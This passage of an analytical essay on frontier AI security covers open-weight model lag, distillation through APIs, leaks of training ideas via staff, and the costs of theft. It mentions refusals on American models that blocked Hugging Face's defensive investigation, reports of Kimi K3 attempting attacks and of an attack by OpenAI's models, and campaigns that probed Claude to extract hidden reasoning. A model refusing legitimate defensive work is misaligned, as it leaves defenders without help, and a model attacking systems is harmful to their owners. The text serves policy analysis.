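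The defences also take longer to build. A software company can write a patch in days and send it to millions of machines. Protecting a population against a new pathogen may require vaccines, drug stockpiles, better ventilation and systems for detecting outbreaks, some of which take years to put in place.

Suppose a closed model could help a small group make a dangerous pathogen, an open-weight model would match it in six months, and adequate defences would take three years to build. Perfect weight security would then keep the capability out of reach for only a sixth of the time the defences need. That delay may still prevent an attack during those six months, but it does not give defenders enough time to finish.

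If developers stop publishing models with this capability, or remove the relevant knowledge before they publish, no open-weight model will end the lead, and weight security can protect the public for the whole three years. In biology, restrictions on open release and protection against theft are therefore both necessary. Securing closed weights gives little lasting protection if an equally dangerous model will soon be public, and a developer that holds back an open release does little to reduce the risk if its weights are easy to steal.

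Developers sometimes consider what existing open-weight models can do when deciding whether to release their own. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology. It found that another open-weight model already performed at or near the same level and concluded that the release might add a small amount of new risk. The comparison could support releasing gpt-oss only because another developer had already made its model's weights public.

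### The lag depends on who publishes

The open-weight lag depends on whether developers such as Z.ai can build models close to the frontier, in some cases perhaps with the help of distillation, and on whether they choose to publish them. If every developer stopped releasing stronger open-weight models today, the lag would grow by about a month every month for as long as the frontier kept advancing. It would rise from six or seven months now to about 18 in a year. At AISI's doubling time, an 18-month lag corresponds to a factor of about 14 in task length.

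Developers can choose when to release a model's weights. Moonshot, for example, made Kimi K3 available as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, CAISI and AISI completed a preliminary assessment and found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3, which it announced in August. It delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to complete safety evaluations and strengthen its protections. It gave selected partners access first, describing this in language that echoed Project Glasswing. Wagner, who researches AI governance at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. Two weeks is short compared with the time users and companies need to install patches.

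Governments could also lengthen the lag. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Trump administration appeared in August to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covered certain closed models but reportedly not open ones. An American rule would not bind Chinese developers, which published all the leading open-weight models in the government tests above. It might limit who could host or use their models in the United States, but anyone abroad could still download them.

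A longer lag would also have drawbacks for defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's models because the safeguards on American frontier models prevented their use. Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos thinks this is overstated and that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all.

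A company that relaxes its security because open-weight models are only four months behind is relying on other companies to keep publishing model weights. If they stop, it may not be able to rebuild its defences in time.

### What a theft adds at different times

Open-weight models make some closed models hardly worth stealing. CAISI rated the open-weight GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2 in overall capability, so since June 2026 a thief has had little to gain from stealing GPT-5.2 for its general abilities.

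Mythos Preview shows how a model's weights can lose value to a thief within months. In April 2026, stealing them would have given a thief a far better ability to build exploits than any downloadable model offered, while organisations were still using the same model to find their own flaws. By September, the thief could have downloaded GLM-5.3, which built nearly as many exploits on Anthropic's test. However, Mythos 5 was still far ahead of GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's own figures.

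A developer that wants to spend its security budget where theft would give attackers the most new capability should therefore protect its unreleased and restricted models first. It can relax the protection of an older model once tests, preferably private ones, show that an open-weight model matches it on the dangerous tasks.

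## What distillation through an API copies and what it leaves behind

Anthropic and three American government agencies accuse several Chinese developers, including makers of the best open-weight models, of training their models on answers from closed American models. If answers were enough to reproduce a model, securing its weights would do little to protect it. What a student model learns from those answers depends on how the training works and on what its developer already has.

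### From prompts to a trained student

The student's developer first chooses prompts that cover the skills the student should learn. To improve the student's coding, the developer collects coding problems, buggy programs and feature requests, and can have the teacher write more of them. The developer then sends each prompt to the teacher, often several times, and stores the answers.

The developer then filters the answers, because the student model will copy the teacher's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The developer can run tests on a program or compare a mathematical result with a known solution. If neither kind of check is available, it can have another model grade the answers. It then trains the student to produce each remaining answer when given the matching prompt.

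The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and the training rewards successful attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes developers using its Claude models to generate tasks for this training, and DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers. But the student must make the attempts itself. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, notes that generating these attempts takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning. So an API customer still needs many chips for this stage.

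### Sampled text and full probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. An API user normally receives only the tokens it picks, while someone with the weights can read all the probabilities. These two kinds of data allow different training objectives. If *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's, the quantities that training tries to reduce are:

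loss from sampled text = −log *q*(the token the teacher wrote)

loss from full probabilities = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*), added up over every token *v* in the vocabulary

Suppose only three words could come next. The teacher gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student gives them 20%, 50% and 30%. If the teacher writes the first word, the sampled-text loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Training then makes the student more likely to write that word, but that one sample doesn't show that the teacher also gave the second word a 30% chance. The full-probability loss is 0.6 × 1.61 + 0.3 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 1.20, or about 1.29, and reducing it moves all three of the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

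With enough samples, the loss on sampled text averages out to the loss on the teacher's full probabilities, so a student model can learn the teacher's preferences from text, but slowly. If the teacher gives a word a 60% probability, a customer who sampled that position 100 times could typically estimate the probability to within about five percentage points. To learn as much as the full probabilities reveal, the customer would have to repeat this sampling at every position in every answer.

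Distillation originally meant training one model to match another's probabilities. Interconnects says this isn't possible with API models because they don't expose the right information. Some APIs have returned probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, which gives a customer more than the text alone but less than the full set of probabilities. Engineers call training on text alone black-box distillation and matching probabilities white-box distillation. *EasyDistill* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that supports both.

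A thief with the weights can also have the teacher score text the student wrote. This is useful because the student makes mistakes the teacher wouldn't, so the teacher's own answers rarely show how to recover from them.

Alibaba measured the benefit using only its own models. In its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a student with 8 billion weights scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, after training on a teacher's text. Alibaba then trained the student on its own attempts, using the teacher's full probabilities as the target, which raised the score to 74.4% and took 1,800 hours of chip time. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point took 17,920 hours and reached only 67.6%. A thief who wanted a smaller, cheaper version of a stolen model could train a student on the stolen model's probabilities in the same way, provided the two models' tokens could be matched.

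### What hidden reasoning withholds

Leading models write out long reasoning before they answer, and closed developers usually hide it or show only a summary. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning on a hard problem and then a 300-token solution, a customer who sees only the solution gets about 3% of the text. The hidden reasoning includes failed attempts and the checks that exposed them, which a student model could use to learn when to give up on an approach.

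According to Interconnects, fear of distillation is probably why Google quickly went from showing its Gemini models' reasoning to hiding it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that Claude returns a reference to its raw reasoning instead of the text. In one case, a developer tested more than 12,000 requests designed to extract the reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the developer used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

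Customers can also ask for a worked explanation. An explanation written afterwards may leave out the false starts, but it still shows a route to the answer. Even an answer alone can be useful, because a developer can check its student model's attempts against it during reinforcement learning. Hiding the reasoning makes copying less efficient and leaves more of the work and computation to the copier.

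### The accusations

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission to train a rival model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic published the most detailed figures in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

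In a 10 June letter to two senators, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory. By September it had raised its count for Alibaba to 151 million, covering a period that partly overlapped with the earlier one.

| Developer | Period or date of disclosure | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
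| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

The campaigns mostly targeted coding, reasoning, tool use and the ability to carry out long tasks. These are among the skills customers pay for in closed models.

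In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations against the same four companies, plus StepFun and Z.ai, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data.

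The agencies date DeepSeek's R1 model to early 2025 but list GPT-5, which came out that August, among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. So GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original R1. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3, but they don't say so in that passage.

The responses from China focus more on the motives behind the accusations than on the figures. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and says the whole industry uses distillation. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic also argued for American controls on chip exports in its February announcement.

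Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Alibaba has denied an allegation about the supply of chips, but that denial did not cover distillation.

### Query counts and capability

Even if Anthropic's counts are all correct, they measure only how much text left its servers, and a rival's model may have gained a lot or a little from that text. Anthropic can't watch its rivals' training runs. It says that Alibaba used the transcripts for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but outsiders can't check this. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank on technological competition, treats Anthropic's figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

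The totals may also include exchanges that never became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days, gave the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic also says Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training software. A developer can gain a good deal from using a strong assistant in this way without copying it.

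The agencies infer the importance of distillation partly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Interconnects is more sceptical. In February it thought the 150,000 exchanges first attributed to DeepSeek would have a negligible effect on that company's next model, but that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected enough to improve theirs meaningfully. It still did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' abilities. Anthropic's later figure for DeepSeek is about 80 times higher than the first.

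Trends in capability don't settle the question either. SCSP estimates from Epoch AI's index that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The gap grew while the alleged distillation campaigns continued, which might suggest that distillation alone didn't drive the convergence, but it might have grown even more without them. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers made real advances and that benchmark scores can't separate these from the effects of distillation.

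### What 28.8 million answers amount to

The June allegation involves enough answers to test the idea that a rival could rebuild a model from its answers alone. If each of the 28.8 million answers had 2,000 tokens, they would total 57.6 billion tokens, or about 0.4% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3.

A common rule of thumb is to train a model from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight. By that rule, 57.6 billion tokens would suit a model with about 3 billion weights, less than 1/200 of V3's size. The student therefore needs to start from a strong base model trained on other text.

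The length of the answers is uncertain. For the campaigns disclosed in February, Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, because reasoning and long coding tasks produce a lot of text. The table multiplies both of Anthropic's counts for Alibaba by those lengths and compares the totals with V3's training data.

| Assumed tokens per exchange | 28.8 million exchanges | Share of V3's training data | 151 million exchanges | Share of V3's training data |
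|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 58 billion | 0.4% | 302 billion | 2% |
| 10,000 | 288 billion | 2% | 1.5 trillion | 10% |
| 25,000 | 720 billion | 5% | 3.8 trillion | 26% |

Alibaba uses more training data than V3's developer did. It trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*. Even the largest total in the table would be only about a tenth of that, and filtering would reduce it further.

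The same answers are a large amount of data compared with what post-training uses. Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens of example answers at that stage. Even at 2,000 tokens each, the 28.8 million answers would contain nearly three times as many. Distillation can thus supply most of the data for post-training but very little of the data for pretraining.

### What students gain in experiments

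Early experiments suggested that students mostly copied their teachers' style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless the training answers covered the task well. Starting from a better base model helped more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

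Training on full reasoning has since produced much larger gains. In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-weight base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It trained one version on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, including R1's reasoning, and the other by reinforcement learning without a teacher. The scores are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
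|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student trained on R1's examples | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Same base, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The student scored seven to nine points below its teacher on each test and well above the version trained without a teacher. Distillation can therefore be a very effective shortcut for a developer with a good base model. But DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use all of its reasoning, so the experiment took place under better conditions than a closed API offers.

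The size of the student also matters. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on AIME and 33.8% on GPQA Diamond. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), Li, Yue and colleagues found that models of 3 billion weights or fewer didn't consistently benefit from a strong teacher's long reasoning and often learned more from shorter, simpler examples.

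Better methods are making small students more useful. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a student with 4 billion weights that beat several models of about 32 billion on difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. Long reasoning helps in those fields, and a developer can often check the answers. High scores on these tests don't show that a small student has the broad factual knowledge of a model many times its size.

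Distillation can also make the student worse. Interconnects reports many cases in which a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly did so, and describes choosing and mixing the data as a research problem in its own right, which buying more answers does not solve.

For weight security, it matters most whether dangerous skills also transfer. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, a student could gain biological or cyber abilities even when the teacher's answers contained little about those subjects. This is plausible, because better general reasoning helps with almost any task. However, Anthropic describes the result only in general terms and is campaigning for action against distillation. If Anthropic is right, a developer can't prevent the transfer just by having the teacher refuse dangerous questions. Anthropic also says that the teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student.

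### From "distillation works" to "weights need little guarding"

The argument against weight security is strongest when anyone can query the model and a rival already has a good base model. The rival may then acquire much of the queried model's skill at coding or mathematics without stealing its weights. A criminal group with no base model or training team can't do the same, though it can download the distilled model if the rival publishes it.

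Distillation also depends on access, because a rival can't train on the answers of a model it can't query. Anthropic says that all the attacks it identified between February and September targeted its generally available models, and that it saw no attempts on the restricted Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

Distilling a weaker model still helps a rival. In its June letter, Anthropic argued that distillation would speed up China's progress towards Mythos Preview's capabilities, though the Alibaba campaign collected answers from the publicly available Opus models. Interconnects also warns against assuming that a student model can't surpass its teacher, noting that one of Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models once overtook the larger Opus, largely thanks to distillation from it. But to surpass its teacher, a student needs more than the teacher's answers, such as reinforcement learning or better data.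 The rival has to supply these itself, and may do so long after a thief could have been running the restricted model.

Distilling a model takes time even when the model is public. The 28.8 million exchanges took 45 days to collect. A company might use a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival might then need 45 days to collect answers and another 45 to train on them. The rival's student model would be ready six months after the original, which a thief could have had from the first day.

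A determined copier can move faster than that average. Anthropic says that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a rate that would produce 28.8 million in about ten days. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The delay before a model's release therefore slows copying more than the time needed to collect answers does.

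The developer can still intervene while the copying is under way. If it blocked nine requests in ten and the rival couldn't make up the loss, the same collection would take 450 days instead of 45. Open-weight models currently lag by several months, so one would probably have caught up by then. The agencies also advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, which makes the collected data less useful. Neither measure works against someone who has stolen the weights.

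### What weight security leaves open

Strong weight security does little to stop a rival that can get what it wants through the API. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, 57.6 billion tokens would cost about $1.4 million, while RAND's fourth security level is meant to stop operations costing up to $10 million. A rival with its own base model and chips might therefore find it cheaper and less risky to buy answers than to break into a well-defended data centre, and moving from the fourth level to the fifth wouldn't change that.

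At the same rate, a campaign of 151 million exchanges, each 10,000 tokens long, would cost about $38 million, not including training. That is still far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop a leading model from scratch, but it pays only for the model's answers.

A company with a public API therefore has to watch for large-scale copying as well as guard its weights to protect its lead. Anthropic and the agencies both recommend better detection and more information sharing between companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, according to Music Business Worldwide. Such measures can also inconvenience honest customers. A researcher who sends thousands of similar questions to test a model may look much like someone copying it, and would get misleading results if the company altered the answers.

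American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). Anthropic has asked Congress to penalise laboratories that do it and to close loopholes that give Chinese developers access to advanced chips. According to Interconnects, distillation is almost impossible to prevent completely while a model is on sale, and chip restrictions will probably have far more effect than attempts to stop it.

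A developer that sees copying as an extreme risk can keep its best model out of the API, but it then loses sales. According to Interconnects, no leading laboratory is likely to stop offering an API soon.

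## What leaks with ideas and departing staff

To copy a model through its API, a rival has to send millions of requests, which the model's owner may notice. An engineer who changes jobs can bring a training method to a rival without any such requests. If rivals learn a developer's best ideas this way, they may be able to build an equally good model and have little reason to steal the developer's.

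### Aschenbrenner's case for protecting ideas first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that American developers must keep China and other states from getting their weights or their "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs behind their models. He thinks the secrets need the strongest protection years before the weights do.

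His reason in 2024 was that companies were already developing the methods for building a model that could do the work of AI researchers, so spies could take them years before the model's weights existed. He thought stolen weights would matter far more once there was such a model, but that China would gain little from GPT-4's weights without the method that produced them. He expected developers to run short of text to train on and to need new techniques, such as reinforcement learning and training on generated data, to keep improving their models.

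Aschenbrenner guesses that American export controls raise the cost of computing for Chinese developers about threefold, and he complains that American companies leak ideas worth just as much. He thinks that keeping a lead in ideas secret could, over several years, be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power.

He describes the protection of these ideas in 2024 as dismal. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, companies hardly checked anyone's background, and researchers gossiped at parties in San Francisco. He still thinks companies can defend their secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. People at quantitative trading firms told him that an hour's conversation could destroy their firms' advantage, yet those firms keep their secrets.

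He also wanted work on weight security to start immediately, because securing weights against states requires new hardware and differently designed data centres. He worries most about China stealing the weights of a model that can automate AI research and using it to catch up, even from far behind.

Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months, and that without leaks a few of them would pull far ahead of open-weight models. The 24 months have passed, and open-weight models are still only months behind. This is consistent with leaks, but equally consistent with Chinese developers finding the ideas themselves.

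### Why companies can't lock ideas in one place

A company can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers, but not its training methods, which may exist in code, internal documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who uses them. RAND's study of algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026 after consulting 20 experts, treats this as the main difference between the two kinds of asset.

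Valuable ideas can be small and simple. The experts thought that something as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. Outsiders can also work out some ideas from the finished product, although a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of a reasoning model as an insight that others easily notice and reverse-engineer.

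The study lists 44 ways to steal insights, in nine categories that range from running malicious code to recruiting employees and tampering with suppliers. It takes 38 of them from RAND's earlier list for weights. The six new ones are:

- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing information out of staff in apparently innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
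- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later gives secrets away.

Most of these methods would be impractical for copying terabytes of weights but could capture a diagram or a few lines of code. The experts rated several as feasible even for amateurs, including going through former employees and using exposed passwords. They worried most about intelligence gathered from people, especially employees who reveal something by accident. A company's own AI tools are another risk, because a coding assistant that can search all of the company's code may show employees material they don't have permission to open.

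### Compartments and their cost to research

The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing research into separate areas and showing people only what their work requires. The study defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), based on the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of measures added | Effect on work |
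|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intrusions on important machines | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with codewords, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices | Noticeable |
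| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, limits on travel and remote work | Likely to change how the company operates |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by leading states | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Severe |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how the data affects another team's secret training recipe. Without compartments, she asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, she goes through her manager and receives a summary. At ISL3, the company removes the recipe's techniques from the summary and logs the transfer. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify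 her as the source of a leak.

At ISL5 Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators pass on her question, two researchers in an isolated building write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and someone carries it on a storage device to a handover point. If the answer raises another question, she presumably has to start again.

The study gives no figure for how much research this would lose. The experts who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense mostly agreed that security was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost at a particular company. At the same security level, protecting weights restricts daily work less.

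### How much a year of ideas is worth

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a yearly gain of 2<sup>12/8</sup>, or 2.8 times, which they round to threefold. Aschenbrenner uses nearly the same rate, half an order of magnitude a year (10<sup>0.5</sup>, or 3.2 times), and expects further gains from better ways of using finished models.

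A year of progress would amount to a factor of 1.8 if the true halving time were 14 months, and a factor of 5.3 if it were five months. An average also doesn't show how uneven progress is, since some ideas may contribute far more than others.

The threefold figure counts published ideas as well as secret ones. Aschenbrenner notes that researchers published everything until a couple of years before he wrote. Spying gains a rival only the ideas it hasn't already read about or discovered itself, so a year's secrets are probably worth less than a year's progress.

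At his rate, a company needs two years of ideas that rivals don't obtain to build a lead worth ten times more computing, and four years to build a hundredfold lead. Open-weight models have mostly trailed closed ones by three to seven months. If progress is threefold a year, seven months is worth only 1.9 times more computing. This lag gives little sign of a tenfold lead, though it also reflects differences in chips and data, so it doesn't directly measure how many secrets a company has kept.

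A single developer can gain more than the average. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 reportedly competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth as much computing power, partly because of better algorithms. But the analysts they cite estimate that DeepSeek spent well over $500 million on hardware in total, so even this unusually efficient developer needed a large budget.

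### From o1 to R1 in four months

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Brundage says the R1 paper describes an approach similar to the one OpenAI had already demonstrated, in which reinforcement learning leads a model to produce longer and more useful reasoning.

The four-month gap doesn't show whether someone leaked OpenAI's method to DeepSeek. DeepSeek could have learned the general idea from OpenAI's public demonstration and worked out the details, or it could have been working on the same approach before o1 came out. It may also have distilled o1, though Brundage had not seen conclusive evidence that it did.

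Several of the ingredients were already public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' examples of insights include a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017, a 2021 method of training one model to check another's solutions to mathematics problems, and a 2022 paper on prompting models to reason in steps. A capable team that had read these papers could plausibly have combined their ideas without espionage. DeepSeek also had a strong base model, V3, to apply the method to.

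The right response depends on which explanation is correct. Compartmentalizing the research might have prevented a leak. If DeepSeek learned from the demonstration, OpenAI could have delayed DeepSeek only by revealing less or releasing o1 later. OpenAI could have done nothing about independent discovery. After January 2025, rivals could learn DeepSeek's version of the method without a leak, because DeepSeek had published it.

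Simple arithmetic shows how much a company might gain from secrecy. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and rivals learn each idea after four months. The leading company's algorithms are then ahead by a factor of 3<sup>4/12</sup>, or 1.4. If strictly limiting which staff know each idea extends the delay to a year but slows the company's own progress by a tenth, to a factor of 3<sup>0.9</sup>, or 2.7 a year, its lead grows to 2.7. But if rivals would discover the ideas themselves after six months, the lead is only 1.6, which is a small improvement on 1.4 for so much disruption.

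Aschenbrenner says that America would do better to research at 90% of its present speed and keep the resulting advantage than to go at full speed and have everything stolen. He adds that no single company wants to slow down while its competitors don't. His comparison assumes that secrecy works almost perfectly and that, without it, rivals get everything at once, but the evidence from R1 can't establish either assumption.

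Rivals can also fail to discover something on their own. In Aschenbrenner's account of the early atomic bomb projects, the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld his measurements on graphite. A German physicist had made an error in the same measurement and had no published result to check it against, so the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner calls the decisive wrong path. Secrecy may gain more time than usual when the secret would correct a rival's mistake.

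### What courts have found about departing staff

Court records show what some employees took and how hard it is to prove that a rival used it. The best-documented AI case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that from May 2022 he uploaded confidential files to a personal account while pursuing business in China. He later founded a company there that proposed to build systems for training large AI models.

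At the trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages of material, mainly about how to build a supercomputer for AI. It described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. A buyer would have needed money and suppliers to build the supercomputer, and would then have had to develop a model to run on it.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding no indication at the trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison.

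Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him. So far, the courts have found that he stole technical secrets, but not that he did so for the Chinese state.

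According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. Two thousand pages of plain text come to about six megabytes. A model with a trillion weights is roughly 300,000 times larger, so nobody could take it out this way.

In the second case, Elon Musk's company xAI sued its rival OpenAI in September 2025, a month after suing a former xAI employee. It accused OpenAI of obtaining trade secrets, including source code for xAI's chatbot Grok, through former xAI staff, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, allowed xAI to amend it, and dismissed it for good in June.

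Lin found that xAI had failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. That doesn't establish that the former employees took nothing. She also said that xAI had equated asking a recruit about past experience with receiving trade secrets, according to Sabah's *Elon Musk'ın şirketi xAI'ın 'ticari sırlarını çaldığı' iddiasıyla OpenAI'a açtığı dava düşürüldü*. She found no evidence that Xuechen Li, the engineer at the centre of the case, had told OpenAI about xAI's work during his interview.

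Companies have to be able to ask recruits what they have done, and engineers can't forget what they have learned. Someone who explains in an interview why an experiment failed may save a new employer months of work without handing over a file. Such conversations leave little evidence and rarely reach court, so two cases can't show how often ideas move with staff. Neither case was about stolen weights.

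### An idea still needs a training run

Suppose a leading developer's next model would take 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and a rival obtains a year's worth of ideas at the threefold rate. The rival then needs a third as much computing:

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

That still exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold above which the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule controlled closed weights. The table shows how many chips a 90-day run would need for different gains, if each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second.

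| Gain from the ideas | Operations needed | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 161,000 |
| 1.8-fold | 2.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 89,000 |
| 3-fold | 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 54,000 |
| 5.3-fold | 9.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 30,000 |
| 10-fold | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 16,000 |
| 100-fold | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,600 |

At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 54,000 chips would cost about $230 million for 90 days. Criminals can't run an operation of that size, and most small states would struggle to obtain the chips. With a hundredfold gain, the top of Aschenbrenner's range, the cost would be about $7 million, which a small state could afford. But at his rate, that gain takes four years of secrets, and the state would still need training data and experienced engineers.

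Someone who steals the weights doesn't need a training run at all. A model performs about two operations for each active weight when it processes a token, one multiplication and one addition. (Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and those are the active ones.) For a model with 100 billion active weights, the computing in the original training run would be enough to generate:

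5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens

At a billion tokens a day, the thief would take almost 7,000 years to use that much computing. A criminal group that wanted only one billion tokens would need 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, about a millionth of what even the smaller training run requires. It would need enough chips to hold the model in memory, but far fewer than a training cluster has.

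A leaked training idea can therefore replace stolen weights for a rival with tens of thousands of chips, but it hardly helps a criminal group or a small state. The idea may even be worth more to the rival than the weights, because it can also improve every later model.

Ideas for improving or using finished models are an exception. Fine-tuning methods, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools can take few resources to apply, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams or even individuals could use them to make public models more capable. A criminal group could apply such an idea to an open-weight model. That would narrow the gap between the open-weight model and a stolen one, though the group could also apply the idea to the stolen model.

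### From leaked ideas to less-guarded weights

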